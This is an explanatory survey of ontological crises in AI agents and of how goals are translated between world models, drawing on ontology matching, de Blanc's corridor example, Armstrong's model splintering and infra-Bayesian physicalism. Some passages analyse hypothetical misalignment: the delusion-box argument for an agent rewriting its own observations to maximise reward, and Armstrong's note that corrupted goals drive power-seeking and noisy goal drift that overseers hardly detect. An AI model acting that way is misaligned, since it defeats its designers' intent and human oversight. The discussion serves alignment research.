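# Ontological Crisis and the Translation of Goals Between World Models

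## The basic ideas: agents, goals, ontologies and alignments

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is not well defined in its current model of the world. This happens when someone states the goal in the terms of one model and the agent later adopts another model that lacks those terms. The goal must then be translated into the new model before the agent can continue planning. The idea comes from the theory of artificial agents, but translation between models is a general problem. Database engineers face it when they merge two companies' records, and logicians face it when they compare two theories of the same subject.

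### Agents, world models and utility functions

Here, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It predicts the results of its actions using a *world model*, which describes which states are possible, how actions change them, and what the agent observes in each. Its *utility function* assigns a number to every possible state (or history of states), with higher numbers for those the agent prefers.

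A simple example of an agent is a heating controller for one room that plans, unlike an ordinary thermostat, which is only a switch. Its world model has three states (cold, mild and hot) and two actions (heater on and heater off). A slightly unreliable thermometer supplies the observations. According to the model, an hour of heating turns a cold room mild with probability 0.8 and leaves it cold with probability 0.2, while a cold room without heating stays cold. The utility function assigns 1 to mild and 0 to the other two states. Looking one hour ahead from a cold room, heating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and not heating has an expected utility of 0, so the agent turns the heater on. The utility function is defined only over the model's states, so if the model had no mild state, the function could not assign 1 to it.

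Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes such a model as two probability distributions, p(s′ | s, a) for the next state given the present state and the action, and p(o | s) for the observation given the state. (Zhu also warns that people use "world model" loosely, for anything from a learned simulator to a video predictor.) With finitely many states, the model fits into a few matrices. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats this case, with one transition matrix per action and one matrix of observation probabilities. The heating agent needs two 3 × 3 transition matrices and, if its thermometer has three readings, a 3 × 3 observation matrix.

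A designer could attach the utilities to the thermometer's readings instead of the room's states, but the agent would then do equally well by warming the thermometer. De Blanc objects to such goals because a signal is only a proxy for the changes the designer cares about. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise proposes to define utility on the environment model the agent learns, so that the agent gains nothing by deluding itself. However, the goal then depends on what the model contains.

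Many current systems have no explicit world model: their designers train them to act, and nobody writes down any states. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has a world model all the same. They consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals and whose chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. They offer it either-or goals and watch which branch it pursues, since the choice reveals which branch is likelier to succeed. From enough such choices an algorithm recovers every transition probability P of the environment, with an error of at most

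√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

That is about 0.06 for P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1. They proved that no useful estimate is possible for agents that optimise only the immediate next step. The original proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it fully, and that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the last two assumptions, though the estimates are worse for agents that randomise.

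The theorem suggests that capable agents are unlikely to avoid the problem by having no model at all. However, it takes the environment's states as given. It shows that the agent's choices carry information about transitions between those states, but not that the agent itself divides the world into those states.

### Two senses of "ontology"

De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" almost interchangeably. In this first sense, an agent's ontology is the states and entities in its model: cold, mild and hot for the heating agent, or atoms and their movements for a more elaborate one.

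Computer scientists also use the word "ontology" for something that people write and publish. *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2009) defines an ontology in this sense as a designed artifact that sets out classes, attributes and relations for a domain, with constraints on their use. Such ontologies are a layer of the semantic web, the effort to put data on the web in a form that programs can combine. The standard language for them is OWL, the Web Ontology Language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* places OWL among the description logics, a family of formal logics popular for specifying ontologies.

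An OWL ontology about conferences might have the classes Person, Author and Paper, and a property, writes, that links authors to papers. A particular person or paper is an *instance* of a class. Axioms constrain the vocabulary. A subclass axiom makes every Author a Person, and a disjointness axiom rules out anything being both a Person and a Paper. From these two axioms, a reasoning program can conclude that no author is a paper. Real ontologies can be large. The ontology of adult mouse anatomy that researchers have long used for testing has 2,744 classes and, in its 2007 version, had around 4,500 subclass axioms, according to *Experiences from the anatomy track in the ontology alignment evaluation initiative* (2017).

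Axioms usually capture only part of a term's meaning, as Guarino (1998) argued in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*. His example is a table with blocks on it. A list of which block is above which describes a single arrangement. The meaning of "above" is closer to a rule that gives the right list for every possible arrangement, and Guarino calls a set of such rules a *conceptualization*. He uses the word "ontology" for the axioms, which rule out some absurd readings of the vocabulary without fixing the intended one. Suppose the axioms require only that nothing is above itself, and that if one block is above a second and the second is above a third, then the first is above the third. "Heavier than" also satisfies both axioms, so a word can have different meanings in two systems that share every axiom about it.

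### Matching two ontologies

Different people write different ontologies for the same subject, and a research field studies how to connect them. In the introduction to their textbook *Ontology Matching*, Jérôme Euzenat and Pavel Shvaiko imagine a bookseller and a university library that want to trade. The seller's ontology uses the term "book" where the library's uses "volume". Both have prices, but only one includes tax, so a program has to multiply by a tax rate to convert between them. *Ontology matching* is the process of finding such connections, and a *matching system* is a program that does it.

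Ontology matching systems are often tested on ontologies about conferences. The *Conference track* (2023) of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), a yearly comparison of matching systems, offers 16 ontologies about organising conferences, with between 14 and 140 classes each. Some are based on conference software, others on conference web pages or the knowledge of insiders. In a similar toy example, the first ontology has the classes Person, Author, Paper, Reviewer, Event and Chair, where a Chair heads the whole conference. The second has Person, Author, Submission, CommitteeMember, Workshop and Chair, where a Chair runs only a single session.

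A *correspondence* is a statement that a term or expression in one ontology is equal to, broader than, narrower than or overlapping with one in another. A set of correspondences between two ontologies is an *ontology alignment*. Researchers usually shorten this to "alignment", which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human intentions. In the textbook's *Terminology*, "mapping" means only a directed alignment, which sends each term to at most one term in the other ontology. A correspondence often has a confidence between 0 and 1. *Ten Challenges for Ontology Matching* (Shvaiko and Euzenat, 2008) gives the example of two shop catalogues with the headings "Photo and Cameras" and "Cameras and Photo". A system that compares words and structure might give their equality a confidence of 0.67, and would accept it if its threshold were 0.55.

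To score a system, one needs a *reference alignment*, i.e., the set of correspondences that the scorers treat as correct. Suppose that experts have agreed on five for the toy pair, and that a system returns four:

| First ontology | Relation | Second ontology | In the reference? | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | equal to | Person | yes | yes |
| Author | equal to | Author | yes | yes |
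| Paper | equal to | Submission | yes | yes |
| Reviewer | narrower than | CommitteeMember | yes | no |
| Event | broader than | Workshop | yes | no |
| Chair | equal to | Chair | no | yes |

*Precision* is the share of returned correspondences that are correct, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of correct correspondences that the system returned, here 3 out of 5, or 0.6. The *F-measure* is their harmonic mean:

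F = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) ≈ 0.67.

The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. A system that returned only the safe pair Person and Person would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. The ordinary average of those is 0.6, but the F-measure is 0.33.

These measures compare two lists, so they can count correct answers as errors. Suppose the system also returned "Author is narrower than Person", across the two ontologies. This follows from the reference alignment and the axiom that authors are persons, but it would count as an error because it is not on the reference list. Euzenat points out in *Semantic Precision and Recall for Ontology Alignment Evaluation* that a fully correct alignment can therefore have low precision.

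Some correspondences, which researchers call *complex*, also need more than one term on a side. If the first ontology had a class AcceptedPaper and the second did not, one could still build the class from the second ontology's other terms. In *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues define an accepted paper as a paper that has some decision which is an acceptance. Complex correspondences matter a good deal for goals, because the new ontology may lack an old term but still have everything needed to express it.

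The OAEI grew out of two separate contests in 2004 and has run yearly campaigns since. A steering committee of organisers and participants, listed on OAEI's *Committees* page, oversees it, and researchers from universities, institutes and a few companies run the individual *tracks*. A track is a set of ontologies to match, together with reference alignments and rules for scoring. In the anatomy track, for example, systems match mouse anatomy with human anatomy. In the interactive track, a simulated user answers a system's questions, sometimes incorrectly. The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participants. The organisers release the test data, developers adapt and submit their systems, and the organisers run these on a common software platform and compute precision, recall and F-measure. Some reference alignments are public, and others stay hidden until scoring is over. OAEI (2026) states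 that it evaluates every system on all tracks where possible, so developers cannot simply pick the track that suits them. The results are presented at a workshop on ontology matching held alongside the International Semantic Web Conference.

### How far the analogy reaches

An agent that changes its world model is in some ways in the library's position. It has an old vocabulary and a new one, and needs to know whether a statement in the first has an equivalent in the second. The kinds of correspondence are the same, and so is the distinction between finding a matching term and building a matching expression. Logical results about when a translation preserves truth do not depend on who wrote the vocabularies, so they apply to any model that can be written as a formal theory.

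Success rates from ontology matching may not carry over to translation between an agent's world models. People write semantic-web ontologies and name the classes in natural language. Of the 1,516 correspondences in the most recent reference alignment that *Experiences from the anatomy track in the ontology alignment evaluation initiative* describes, 946 join terms whose names are identical after simple normalisation. Matching by name is not possible if the new model is a set of numbers inside a neural network. The two ontologies in a test are also chosen to describe overlapping subjects, and Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer (2005), in *Ontology Mapping*, include a shared domain in their definition. Even with these advantages there are gaps, because, as Shvaiko and Euzenat note, designers rely on background knowledge that they leave out of the written ontology, although one can at least ask a designer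 about it.

A learned model need not contain anything that corresponds to a human term. Zhu stresses that its internal states need not correspond one-to-one with the states of the environment. For example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It did so accurately, even for systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force at each point. Its force predictions were poor, and they implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that varied with the slice of data.

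So is "force" simply missing from models of this kind? Not always. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. The original set-up cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave neighbouring bins unrelated codes. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how much of the past the network could use. With a long stretch of past positions it fitted an ellipse to the path, much as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions it developed internal representations of Newtonian force. Two working models of the same kind of orbit can thus differ over whether force is among their terms, and a goal about forces would have an obvious home in only one of them. (Whether one could still build "force" out of the other model's quantities is a separate question, like that of the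 accepted paper.)

For matching methods that work from names, the agent's case seems harder than matching well-labelled ontologies, so a method that fails on those ontologies will probably fail for an agent too, though success on them doesn't carry over. But an agent can also compare what its models predict, because in de Blanc's set-up the old and new models take the same actions as input and predict the same sensors. The library can't make this comparison, since subclass axioms about papers and reviewers don't predict sensor readings.

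## What an ontological crisis is and which agents meet one

De Blanc describes the crisis for an agent whose utility function, U, assigns a number to each state of its old model, O₀. The agent comes to believe that a new model, O₁, is more accurate. It now predicts states of O₁, for which U has no numbers, so it cannot rank its options.

Suppose the heating agent replaces its three states with a model that tracks the air and the walls separately. One new state is warm air between cold walls. The old function assigns 1 to mild and 0 to cold, but it is not defined for this new state. It is not defined for mild air between mild walls either, although a person would easily guess the value.

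An agent can face an ontological crisis only if its goal is defined in terms of a model's states or entities, it can replace that model, and its design doesn't specify how to translate the old model's terms into the new one's. De Blanc doesn't want to stop agents from replacing their models, since an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent". He does imagine that a programmer could give the agent a family of models, write a utility function for one of them, and have a program translate it to all the others before switching the agent on. That agent would never face a crisis when moving between those models, but only because its designers had already solved the translation problem for them.

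### Temperature and diamonds

De Blanc's main illustration is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, the temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms, so a programmer can write the goal as a formula over the atoms' speeds. When the agent adopts quantum theory, its model no longer supplies the speeds that the formula takes as input. The model's states are now wave functions, which do not give each atom a definite speed, and a model built from quantum fields may not include atoms at all.

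Physicists still use the word "temperature", but quantum statistical mechanics defines it by how a system's entropy changes with its energy. For an ordinary gas at room temperature, this quantity is still proportional to average kinetic energy. Near absolute zero it isn't, because quantum particles keep some kinetic energy even at zero temperature. An agent in charge of a very cold sample could therefore translate its old goal into a goal about either quantity. The old formula doesn't determine which, because the two never differed in classical physics.

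Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, develops a similar case in more detail. Its imaginary agent has unlimited computing power and is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems to be crisply defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The programmers can still fail, either because they don't know what carbon is ultimately made of or because they know but can't find carbon in the agent's model.

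Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, each atom is a basic token with a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other 6s. Then experiments reveal the nucleus. A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and knows of no candidate formula for it in general. (De Blanc's own proposal, which matches the structure of the two models, covers only models with finitely many states.)

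Even defining carbon as atoms with six protons leaves open whether carbon-14 counts. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old model could not represent this difference, so the old goal doesn't determine whether it matters. Arbital compares the case to chimpanzees. Once we describe persons by their brain regions and abilities rather than as unanalysed wholes, we have to decide whether a being with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language is a person. Choosing a translation can therefore mean choosing values. An early reader of de Blanc's paper thought the subject involved so many hard philosophical problems that it was premature to search for an algorithm.

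However, *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for typically picking examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve them. That description seems right for the six protons and less so for carbon-14. Even when the answer is obvious to a person, the agent still needs a procedure for finding it.

The examples also all involve revolutions in physics, which may make the problem look more remote than it is. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about matter, and its utility function would have to keep working after that change too.

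### Do people have ontological crises?

Wei Dai's post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* starts with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects, people and pets. A prankster replaces that model with one based on modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input.

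Wei Dai suspects that human goals take similar inputs. In everyday life we treat ourselves, other people and inert matter as basic kinds of thing. A person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. To do the same, an agent whose model contains only particles would need a detailed description of which particles make it up. We also think of pain as something like a tag attached to a person, but physics has no such tags.

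Physics students don't crash, according to Wei Dai, because people mostly don't translate their goals at all. They keep the everyday model and the goals that go with it, and consult physics when they need a better prediction. This works as long as the everyday categories still apply. It may not work for a mind with many copies, or for minds that merge, and Wei Dai leaves open the possibility that no principled translation exists. Colthurst (2013), responding to de Blanc, reports that he knows how to translate his simple utility function to the more complicated universe, but that some higher-order preference still makes the translation seem wrong to him.

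The LessWrong wiki uses the term more broadly, and gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Wei Dai doubts that this is an ontological crisis, or at least a severe one, because a model with gods, people and matter is not very different from one in which the number of gods is zero. The goal of obeying God still makes sense in the new model, so it doesn't need to be translated, though finding that there is nobody to obey can be devastating.

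### Neighbouring problems

A wrong goal is also different from an ontological crisis. If a designer mistakenly assigns 1 to hot instead of mild, the heating agent will overheat the room, but its utility function will still assign a number to every state the room passes through.

Uncertainty about the state does not cause a crisis either, since the agent can still compute expected utilities. De Blanc qualifies this by noting that one could put the old and new descriptions into a single large model and give utilities for only some of its states. The agent would then never change models, and its uncertainty about which model is right would become uncertainty about the state. But it would still have to extend the utility function to the remaining states.

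New situations are harder to distinguish from new models. An image classifier that has learned to rely on colour from pictures of black cats and white dogs will call a white cat a dog. Its inputs are still pixels and its two labels still apply, so its vocabulary has not changed. More varied training data would fix this error but would not help the diamond maximizer, whose utility function needs a new definition of carbon.

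### When the translation goes wrong

De Blanc's definition covers the moment when the goal cannot be interpreted in the new model. Stuart Armstrong's *AI ontology crises: an informal typology* describes what could happen afterwards if the agent interprets its goal badly. Armstrong sees no danger if the agent can no longer understand the world at all, but he thinks this is very unlikely, since the agent's own observations and reasoning led it to the new model. If the agent's utilities are completely scrambled and it cannot influence them, he considers the danger low. A scrambled goal that the agent can influence is very dangerous, because most goals give an agent a reason to gather power, although people might notice its bizarre behaviour. He considers a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added the most dangerous, because people would find the change hard to detect. With only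 a little noise, the danger is still high, but some safety precautions written into the goal may survive.

The typology is useful mainly for showing that a bigger error isn't necessarily more dangerous. I wouldn't rely heavily on its claim that some errors are safe, which commenters disputed. One argued that if the top-level goal were incoherent, a subsystem such as the one that manages memory might direct the agent's behaviour. Another expected an agent that could barely influence its utility to gather resources anyway, in case they helped.

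Armstrong later developed a broader idea, *model splintering*, in which a change of model undermines a concept or leaves it underdefined. He describes a model by its features F, the environments E in which it works, and the probabilities Q that connect them. A refined model must cover all the old environments, so there is a map q from some of its environments back to the old ones. If R is a reward on the old model, any new reward R* carries it over as long as

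R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that q maps back. In the other environments, R* can take any value. The reward splinters when two natural choices of R* disagree there.

For example, suppose that the old model covers only red, smooth cubes and blue, furry eggs, and R counts the red objects. In a refined model, one could count red objects, smooth objects or cubes, or use a weighted sum

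R* = a × (red) + b × (smooth) + c × (cubes), with a + b + c = 1.

All of these agree on the original objects. A new object, a red, furry cube, adds a + c = 1 − b to the total, which is 1 if the agent counts colour alone and 0 if it counts smoothness alone, and the old reward is consistent with both.

Unlike in the diamond maximizer's first discovery, no old word disappears here. "Red" is still a feature of the new model, but redness and smoothness no longer reliably go together, so the goal now has to specify which of them matters. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the human example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. When Yugoslavia broke up, such a person had to choose between loyalties that had previously been compatible.

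Splintering also comes in degrees, and Armstrong wants the agent to treat it as a warning. When the natural readings start to diverge, the agent should act cautiously or ask people which one they meant. Without the restriction to natural readings, every reward would splinter, because one can always add an arbitrary exception for a single new object. Armstrong admits that his definition relies on loose terms here, so a working detector would need a measure of simplicity that he does not supply.

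### Agents that escape, and the price

An agent can avoid an ontological crisis if it cares only about its own inputs. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which considers every computable explanation of its observations and maximises the numbers it receives through a reward channel. When AIXI sees evidence for quantum theory, it shifts its confidence from some explanations to others, as it does after any observation, but its goal is still to maximise those numbers.

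De Blanc's objection, that reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, has a sharper form. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* presents an argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device with which an agent can rewrite its own observations. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r < 1 its average reward without it. The box would provide a constant reward of 1, so trying to use it is worth at least P. Doing without it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The box is therefore the better choice whenever

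P > 1 / (2 − r),

which is about 0.83 for r = 0.8. If there really is such a box, exploration can push P as close to 1 as one likes. Percept-based goals are also only as stable as the sensors. De Blanc assumes a fixed set of sensor readings and leaves open what to do when someone replaces the sensors.

Designers can also avoid a crisis by keeping the agent's ontology fixed. A commenter on Armstrong's typology pointed out that if designers write an agent's prior (its initial probabilities over hypotheses) and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology, so its utility function always applies. But the commenter added that strange new observations will increasingly confuse the agent unless its prior is expressive enough for it to model them in the old ontology.

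Arbital illustrates the second possibility with an agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it looks for the simplest atomic universe that would produce them. It settles on one containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond in that universe, so it keeps its goal but pursues it in a world that does not exist. What it would do in our universe is hard to predict. Giving zero probability to every universe made of quarks produces the same behaviour as not caring what happens in them.

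The agent would still need a translation if it used any model it liked for prediction and kept the old one only for assigning value, which is roughly what Wei Dai thinks people do. It would have to know which old state corresponds to each new prediction.

Hibbard proposes defining utility on a model that the agent has yet to learn. Programmers can supply the model in advance for chess, but Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible for an environment they know nothing about. For the physical world, which lies between these cases, he would have them write *specifications*, such as a name, a description and some pictures of a person, which a program then matches to structures in the learned model.

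In his worked example, the environment has three hidden true-or-false variables, and the agent's observations show two of them. The agent scores 1 when one of its actions equals "the environment variable that is not observed". Once it has learned the model, a matching program finds the variable that fits. The agent can also overwrite its observations, but has a reason not to: at each step there is a 1% chance that the sequence of states will be disturbed, so if it blinds itself it will guess worse. (As Hibbard notes, in a fully predictable environment this reason would disappear once the agent had an accurate model.)

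This deals with the delusion box, but an ontological crisis can still arise in the matching. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may fit no variable or several, and that the match may change as the agent learns. If no variable fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case one later does. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and doesn't discuss how they work. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later restatement, adds that such a utility function must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model does. One late observation could therefore change how the agent values everything before it.

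In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel consider and reject the idea that every physical hypothesis should include a map from its own states to one fixed ontology of value. The map makes hypotheses more complex, and it also makes some absurd claims easy to add. For example, once a hypothesis includes a translation from its states into paperclips, it needs little more complexity to say that a basic constant of physics doubles when all the paperclips are red.

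Infra-Bayesian physicalism assigns value to computations rather than to physical states. A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The *bridge transform* turns this into a belief about which computations the physical world carries out, and the physical states are not used after that. Hypotheses can therefore be compared even if they describe the physical world in entirely different terms. For a diamond maximizer, the relevant computations would be simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" because it represents some kinds of ignorance by a set of probability distributions. With a single distribution, the transform would treat nearly every program as running.

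The theory places a strange restriction on what an agent can want. Roughly, the agent cannot prefer that the universe carry out fewer computations. An agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room, must rank having neither as worst and having both as best (ties aside), so it cannot wish to avoid the red room altogether. The restriction also makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome for every agent, yet people can easily imagine worse. In a later comment, a coauthor called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution so far requires accepting something philosophically strange. The theory also leaves some translation to do, since the designer of a diamond maximizer must still specify the physics that defines diamonds.

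### Is the problem an artifact of the examples?

A commenter on Arbital's article argues that diamond is so easy to define that we are tempted to write its definition directly into a model, though nobody expects to build a real system that way. In the commenter's view, a more plausible system would learn what "programmer" means from its perceptions. If its physical theory changed, the system could find what the word refers to with the same mechanism it used to learn the word, but more likely its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its beliefs about physics.

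I think this is a good objection to hand-written goals as a picture of real systems, and it weakens the first of the three conditions. It weakens the third less, because a learned concept still has to pick out something in the new model, and learning that worked on ordinary carbon may not settle how to classify carbon-14. The mechanism could also fail completely. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers an extreme case in which AI systems' ontologies are so alien that human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into them, but it assumes this as part of a deliberately oversimplified argument. The orbit-predicting networks described earlier suggest a more mixed picture, since some represented force and others did not.

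## Translating a utility function by matching the structure of two models

De Blanc proposes to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then use the old states' utilities. He derives the translation from the structure of the two models, meaning how actions change their states and what the agent observes in each state. This requires no labels, which systems that match written ontologies rely on heavily.

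### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc restricts the method to *finite state models*, which consist of a few matrices, like the heating agent's model. Column j of the transition matrix Tˣ lists the probability of each next state if the agent takes action x in state j. Column j of the output matrix A lists the probability of each observation in state j. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ can have different numbers of states, n₀ and n₁, but they share the same actions and observations.

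A map φ turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀, so it is an n₀ × n₁ matrix whose columns each add up to 1. The translated utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U′(j) = Σᵢ U(i) φᵢⱼ.

For the heating agent, suppose φ sends "warm air between cold walls" to mild with probability 0.7 and to cold with probability 0.3. The new state then has utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

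De Blanc has three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic (identical except for the names of their states), φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching under which all the matrices agree. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He expects near-isomorphism to be common because both models describe the same reality, and so should resemble it and each other.

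The history of science gives this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* discusses how Lavoisier's oxygen replaced phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Both theories treat combustion, respiration and the calcination of metals as the same kind of process, with the smelting of ore as its reverse. The goal of keeping the phlogiston in a piece of metal would therefore have an obvious counterpart in keeping oxygen out. But an old model can be so crude that it barely resembles its successor, and the three requirements don't cover that case.

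### Scoring a map

De Blanc combines two ideas to measure how close φ is to an isomorphism. The first is *bisimulation*. In computer science, two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, so an outside observer can't tell them apart. De Blanc uses an approximate version with a second map, from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. One can predict the effect of action x in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the old transition matrix, and translating the result back. These steps give the matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.

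The second idea, *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how badly a distribution q approximates a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence of distribution q from distribution p is 0 if the two are the same. If p gives an outcome probability 1 and q gives it probability 1/2, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If q gives that outcome probability 0, the divergence is infinite. De Blanc compares two matrices by adding up the divergences of their columns, with the model's own matrix as p and the translated one as q.

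The formula in his paper contains a mistake. For the observations, it compares A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ and A₀ with φA₁φ⁻¹, but the dimensions of these matrices don't fit. In the example below, φ⁻¹ is a 5 × 4 matrix and A₀ is 3 × 4, so one can't multiply them. The accompanying text gives the terms he evidently intended: A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. Only the states need translating, because both models share the same observations. The corrected criterion is to choose φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

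Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

In a LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, given that D(p‖q) generally differs from D(q‖p). The asymmetry seems harmless here because swapping the two models and their maps leaves the total unchanged. The infinite penalties matter more because they partly determine which map is chosen.

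### The corridor

De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It observes only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's intuition is that it should still stand at the right end or, less plausibly, one step away from it because the corridor is longer than expected.

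He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which means starting from random values and repeatedly making small improvements. This was the best φ from ten runs:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
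| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition. The middle cell is split about evenly between the two old middle cells. Suppose φ sent it entirely to old cell 2 instead. Moving left from old cell 2 leads to the left end, but moving left from the new middle cell leads to new cell 2. As long as the two left ends match, the translated prediction would give the true result a probability of zero, and the penalty would be infinite. Sending the middle cell entirely to old cell 3 fails likewise for moves to the right.

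Even the best map predicts some moves badly. Suppose the agent moves right from the middle cell. In the old model, it starts in cell 2 or cell 3, with about equal probability, and ends in cell 3 or cell 4. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ sends old cell 4 to the new right end. It sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to the middle cell with probability 0.283. The translated prediction is therefore the right end with probability 0.50, new cell 4 with 0.36 and the middle cell with 0.14. In the new model, the agent is certain to reach new cell 4, so this column adds log(1/0.36), or about 1.02, to the score.

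De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the ends, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is likelier to come back as either of its neighbours (0.360 and 0.355). (His table for the opposite round trip also has an error: one entry is 0.137 where his maps give 0.001, so its column adds up to more than 1.)

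The goal in this example is easy to translate because the sensors single out the right end. For other goals, it matters that the middle cell is split between two old cells. If the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which seems sensible. If the agent wanted only to stand in old cell 2, the middle cell would be worth about 0.5. The method values the middle cell as if it were a gamble between two old cells, but an agent there knows where it is, and the cell just has no exact counterpart in the old model.

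De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and intractable for large models. The search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though better maps exist, so an agent that ran it once might adopt a poor translation. The maps also grow quickly with the size of the models. If two models each have thirty yes-or-no features, each has about a billion states, and a map between them has about 10¹⁸ entries. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, or two models whose time steps differ in length.

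### A coin that nobody sees

A faster search would not help with goals that depend on something the structure does not determine. Suppose each corridor contains a hidden coin, so each cell becomes two states, one with heads up and one with tails up. The agent never sees the coin, and the coin affects nothing. The agent's utility is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, wherever the agent is standing.

One φ matches the cells as before and matches heads with heads. Another matches the cells in the same way but matches heads with tails. Swapping heads and tails leaves every transition matrix and output matrix unchanged, so the two maps have the same score, but the agent wants heads under the first and tails under the second. The name "heads", which both models use for one of the faces, can't be used to choose between the maps, because the first requirement excludes names. A map that sends each face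 to heads and tails with equal probability scores worse than either, since it discards the information about which face is up.

The agent can't influence this coin, so the tie would not affect its behaviour. But suppose it has a third action that turns the coin over. Swapping the faces still leaves every matrix unchanged. If the agent is 90% confident that a particular face is up, then under one map leaving the coin alone has an expected utility of 0.9 and turning it over has 0.1. Under the other map, these values are reversed. *Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests that the best decision should remain the best after a desirable change of ontology, given the best map in roughly the Kullback-Leibler sense. The corridor example passes this test, but in the coin example two equally good maps lead to opposite decisions.

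One could try to break the tie by matching the face the agent used to think more likely with the face it now thinks more likely. But De Blanc's models don't include starting beliefs, and this method would give the wrong answer if the agent had changed its mind about which face was more likely. If the agent thinks both faces are equally likely, its beliefs can't break the tie, but then turning the coin over doesn't change its expected utility.

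The same problem arises whenever the new model has a *symmetry*, a reshuffling P of its states that leaves all its matrices unchanged. If φ is a best map, then so is φ∘P, which reshuffles the new states before translating them, so structure determines a map only up to symmetries. The utility functions U∘φ and U∘φ∘P agree only if P sends every state to one with the same utility.

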